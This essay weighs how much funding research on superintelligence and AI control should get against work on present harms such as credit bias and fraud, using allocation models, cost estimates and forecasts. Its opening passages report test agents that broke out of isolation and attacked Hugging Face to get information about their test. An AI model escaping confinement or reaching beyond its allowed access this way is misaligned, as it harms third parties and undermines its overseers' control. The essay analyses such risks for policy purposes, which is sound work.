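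The case supports funding some superintelligence research even for people who care only about present harms. Methods for confining agents that try to escape are now useful to any company that runs such agents or is connected to the internet. Little of the published work was on this problem. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong analysis of conference papers, only 9 were on control and 45 on the safety of several systems acting together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found just six papers that connected the two fields in discussing the safety of groups of AI systems.

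Ethics researchers can fairly describe the same event as a failure of corporate responsibility. OpenAI chose to run the test, the test's isolation failed, and another company was harmed. Talk of agents "escaping" can distract from those decisions. Better computer security and legal liability for the damage might have prevented the break-in without any theory of superintelligence.

The break-in makes the warning about loss of control harder to dismiss as pure speculation, because one step in the argument has now happened outside a laboratory. It does not show that a future system will cause an existential catastrophe. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and people discovered the attack and stopped it. The break-in also changes very little about bias, job loss and most fraud, since a bank can keep its model confined and still use it to discriminate against women who apply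 for credit.

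## How large a share superintelligence research should have

A foundation that has never diverted money from work on bias or fraud still has to decide how to spend its next million dollars. It might fund research on controlling a superintelligence or audits of credit algorithms, and evidence about crowding out doesn't show which would do more good.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a common method for such choices. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and belongs to the effective altruism movement. Its method splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

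- Scale is the good that people would gain from solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources, so it is high when a problem has little money.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose auditors of credit algorithms have $50 million a year, and every 1 per cent increase in their resources would prevent 0.1 per cent of wrongful refusals. Another $1 million is a 2 per cent increase, so it would prevent 0.2 per cent of them. If the auditors already had $500 million, another $1 million would be a 0.2 per cent increase and would prevent only 0.02 per cent. The refusals are just as unjust in both cases, but the extra money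 does a tenth as much good. A cause can therefore deserve most of the total funding even if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

Tractability can vary just as widely. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce its damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by only 1 per cent where it is slow.

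The method works poorly for some problems. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of it, points out that some problems yield most of their value only when somebody solves the last part. Controlling a superintelligence may be like this, since a method that works nine times out of ten could still end in disaster. By contrast, auditing half the banks protects roughly half their customers. Neglectedness also doesn't matter when each extra dollar does the same amount of good. For example, a second lawyer for people who were wrongly refused credit can help about as many clients as the first, as long as enough people still need help.

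### A model with diminishing returns

For most research, each extra dollar probably achieves less than the one before. A simple model of this is

total benefit = a ln S + b ln P

where S is spending on superintelligence research, P is spending on other AI threats, and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, every doubling of S adds the same benefit. Another dollar for superintelligence research adds a ÷ S, and another dollar for other AI threats adds b ÷ P. The weight a combines the scale and tractability of superintelligence research, and dividing by S accounts for neglectedness.

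Suppose a is 1, b is 3 and the total budget is 100. The split is best when the next dollar does equal good in both places, so 1 ÷ S must equal 3 ÷ P. P is then three times S, so superintelligence research gets 25 and other AI threats get 75.

Now suppose current spending is 10 on superintelligence research and 90 on other AI threats. The next dollar adds 1/10 if it goes to superintelligence research but only 3/90, or about 0.03, if it goes to other AI threats. It should therefore go to superintelligence research, even though that research should end up with only a quarter of the budget. So someone can consistently believe that superintelligence research should get more money now and that it should not dominate.

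The table shows how the answer changes with the weights.

| a | b | Best split of 100 (S to P) | Where the next dollar does more good at 10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 to 75 | Superintelligence research, by 3 times |
| 2 | 3 | 40 to 60 | Superintelligence research, by 6 times |
| 1 | 6 | 14 to 86 | Superintelligence research, by 1.5 times |
| 1 | 9 | 10 to 90 | Equal |
| 1 | 18 | 5 to 95 | Other AI threats, by 2 times |

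Doubling a raises the best share for superintelligence research from 25 to 40 per cent. Nobody has measured a or b, and most of the dispute about value concerns these two numbers. They depend on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how far extra work would reduce it, and how one weighs the people it would affect.

The best split also depends on how benefits grow with spending. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns are roughly logarithmic in fields with many different problems, because people solve the cheap and easy ones first. US spending on drug research, for example, has grown exponentially, while the number of approved drugs has grown by a roughly constant amount each year. But he expected higher returns in young fields, and cited a study that found a square-root relationship there. If both benefits grew with the square root of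 spending and the weights stayed at 1 and 3, the best split would be 10 to 90, which is already the split in the example.

It is also unclear what to count as current spending. Foundations gave several times as much to superintelligence research as to work on present harms in 2025. If the current split were 80 to 20, with a weight of 1 for superintelligence and 3 for other AI threats, the next dollar would do twelve times as much good if spent on other threats. Adding what banks spend on fraud detection would make P much larger and could reverse this. But fraud detection doesn't help a woman whom a bank's credit model has treated unfairly, so that spending is no reason to give less to bias audits. The model would be better if each threat had its own term. It might then show that bias audits are badly underfunded even if other AI threats as a whole are not.

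### Arguments for a large share

Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent anyone from living later. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10^52 future people, and on that scale even a minute reduction in the risk seems to outweigh any benefit to people alive today. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such calculations often go wrong in three ways. They assume a project lowers the risk in every future century, when it probably does so only for a while. They also ignore other dangers that could end humanity later, and the possibility that the population will never grow so large.

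Later dangers alone greatly affect the value of saving humanity now. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out in each later century, saving it now gains 999 more centuries on average, compared with only four if the chance is one in five.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, avoids most of this objection by leaving future generations out. Jones is an economist at Stanford. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per head. To turn this into a budget, Jones also needs to know how well the spending works. His quick estimate is

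effectiveness (0.01) × risk (0.01) × value of life (180) = 0.018

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. These inputs give a budget of about 1.8 per cent of GDP. Jones then ran a fuller model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. Even 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school. That is over 160 times the highest estimate of private funding for superintelligence research in 2026.

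Jones drew his assumptions from ranges he chose himself, such as a risk of between 0 and 2 per cent, so the average is only as reliable as those ranges. His calculation is still a good argument for spending more in total. It is much less useful for deciding what share superintelligence research should get, because the risk includes misuse, such as a virus that someone designs with AI, and because the money comes out of ordinary consumption. He did not do the same calculation for bias or fraud, which might also need more money.

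*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". It compares a world with risky AI to one in which people give up part of their consumption every year in exchange for guaranteed safety. This shows what such a guarantee would be worth, but research spending can't provide one.

The money could also come from AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. The company then shifts computing power from customers to safety, especially early on. Customers lose services equal to 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the dangerous period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per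 cent if the initial danger is smaller. These figures rest on judgments about risk, as Gan acknowledges, and are not forecasts. But in his model, a larger budget for superintelligence research does not reduce work on other AI threats. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which could benefit both causes.

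Another reason to spend more now is that preparation takes time. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer early work, and work on risks that might come early. Only early work will be done in time if the danger arrives sooner than expected, and if it arrives late, many more people will have joined the field, so each will add less. However, some of those people have already joined, and funding has grown rapidly since 2015, which weakens the case for treating superintelligence research as an almost empty field. A preference for risks that might come early also favours work on viruses designed with AI, since terrorists would not need a superintelligence to make one.

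Price offers an argument that works even if the probability of disaster is low. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rockets. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity, though a limit per flight is hard to apply to a technology that runs all the time.

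He also thinks someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction should have to be much surer than someone who wants to investigate it. In the same way, an emergency department checks many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is far worse than an unnecessary check.

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently terrible story could then stop people from doing anything. Price answers that experts should judge which stories are credible, and adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a strong case for funding some superintelligence research, though engineered viruses deserve attention for the same reason. In the model, Price's argument shows that a is greater than zero, but not whether it is 0.5 or 5.

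### Arguments for a small share

Price relies on probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider such estimates little better than guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of a large one. Nobody has comparable records or theory for loss of control to a superintelligence.

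In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. Showing that this one was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, or a trillion under another.

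Small differences between small probabilities have a large effect on the budget. If a = 1 corresponds to the superforecasters' median and the benefit of research rises in proportion to the risk, the experts' median implies that a is about 8, and the best share for superintelligence research rises from 25 to 73 per cent. A funder who gave both groups equal weight would use the average, 4.5, and spend 60 per cent, so the higher estimate has more influence on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that some people consider extinction immeasurably bad, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority however unlikely it was. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward should govern how one lives.

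Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should be good in that case too. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly be confident in their other claim, that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A funder can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a probability. If b is 3, a foundation that considers 5 per cent the right share for superintelligence research is acting as if a were about 0.16.

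Research on systems that nobody has built may also achieve very little. Jones's model takes this possibility seriously, and the best budget was zero in 33 per cent of his runs. To a good approximation, it is zero when this product is less than 1:

effectiveness × years until the danger × value of removing the avoidable risk

Effectiveness here is the share of the avoidable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would remove. In Jones's main case, effectiveness is 0.5, the danger is 10 years away, and removing the avoidable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product of these three numbers is 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and even the first dollar would not be worth spending. The logarithmic model can't produce this result because it assumes that the first dollar always does enormous good. This biases it against the view that early research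 may achieve nothing.

The best answer to this doubt is that researchers can now test some of their methods on real systems that try to get around their limits, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A method that fails on today's agents is unlikely to work on a superintelligence, though success on them is weaker evidence that it would work.

Other critics think the catastrophe can be prevented more cheaply. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument, which holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, selfish or malicious. On this view, better rules and habits, which are worth having anyway, would also prevent extinction, so research on superintelligence needs little money. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act reasonably and still create a danger when someone combines their results. If "carelessness" covers that case too, the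 argument becomes true but useless, because people still have to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most, and this may require studying the catastrophe itself. That is a good reason to fund some superintelligence research, though not necessarily an expensive programme.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's remedy for a doomsday computer is "don't build one." The October 2025 appeal similarly asked governments for a prohibition. A prohibition might reduce the need for research on control, but governments would still need to know which systems to prohibit and how to detect them.

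People harmed by AI now may also have a claim that isn't captured by adding up benefits. A woman denied credit by a biased model has suffered a wrong, and she can reasonably object to being told that the money for investigating it would do more good for people who may never be in danger. A supporter of superintelligence research could answer that her claim is mainly against the bank and its regulator, and that fines on banks could pay for audits. A catastrophe would also kill her, the supporter could add, and Jones counts only people who are already alive. This answer is fair for a private donor but weaker for a government, which owes its citizens protection from discrimination whatever research it funds.

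Finally, critics may object to who decides how much to spend. Most private money for superintelligence research comes from Coefficient Giving, so one couple's fortune and the judgment of a small staff largely determine how much research there is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to people who reasonably disagree, although they accept that private decision-makers may find forecasts useful. However, Ford and MacArthur are no more democratic, and private donors can pay for things that voters neglect, such as preparation for pandemics. The objection supports having a wider range of funders more than it supports a smaller budget. But relying on one donor makes mistakes more serious, because if Coefficient has overestimated a, the whole field may be too large.

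### Whether superintelligence is remote

Dihal and Brookings both wanted to give superintelligence low priority, partly because they thought it was remote. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. This mattered because, in the most common account of how superintelligence might arrive quickly, AI systems improve themselves. The commentary also cited the modest improvement in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

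The claim about AI agents is now out of date. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

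Both companies have an interest in impressive results, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. METR's measurements are more independent. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This estimate rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to at least 16 hours for one that METR tested in March 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable above that length.

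AI agents did less well in a test of real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that agents can carry out experiments long before they can judge which ones are worth doing.

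Many forecasters still expect a long wait. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute warns that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress. Together, the experts' two figures imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so someone who accepts the forecast can still agree with the point of Russell's asteroid example, that work should start early.

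The belief that superintelligence is far off is therefore no longer a safe reason to give research on it a small share of money and attention, but the evidence doesn't show that superintelligence is close. An agent that can do a few days' work under supervision is far less capable than a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, and even a superintelligent system might remain under control.

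The date may also matter less for the budget than either side assumes. In Jones's model, the best budget is 16.9 per cent of GDP a year if the danger is 5 years away, 15.8 per cent if it is 10 years away, and 10.2 per cent if it is 20 years away. A nearer danger is more urgent but leaves less time for spending to work. Halving the risk reduces the budget more, from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent. Even the Brookings commentary supports continued research on misaligned AI, because work on today's models might give clues about later ones. It disagrees with superintelligence researchers mainly about how much to spend.

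### Whether the dispute is really about the size of the risks

The late-2023 analysis of Google searches ultimately concluded that the question of distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed on the probability and scale of the risks would stop disagreeing about distraction. It argued that everyone would make the risk a priority if there were proof of a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die within a few decades, and that nobody serious would want to discuss it in a policy debate if it were certainly minuscule.

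This argument is convincing in extreme cases. People call something a distraction only if they think it matters less than what it distracts from. If a building is on fire, nobody complains that the alarm interrupted a meeting. The analysis was also right that the two camps disagree more about how much evidence a danger needs before anyone acts on it than about whether future people matter.

Agreement on the risks would settle much less if the agreed figure were somewhere in between. Suppose two funders both put the probability of losing control at 1 per cent, but one thinks research is ten times as effective as the other does. With b at 3, the sceptic might set a at 1 and give superintelligence research 25 per cent of the budget, while the optimist would set a at 10 and give it 77 per cent. They could also agree about effectiveness and still disagree about what a government owes to victims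 of discrimination. Agreement about the future also can't establish whether a grant for research on control has displaced a bias audit, which is a question of fact.

Such agreement is unlikely to come soon anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers paid participants to persuade one another. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

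Funders who disagree about the risks can still agree on some projects. Better ways to confine AI agents, for example, are worth having whether the risk of losing control is high or low. The value of research that would matter only for a superintelligence does depend on the risk, so its share of the budget rests on estimates that nobody can yet check.
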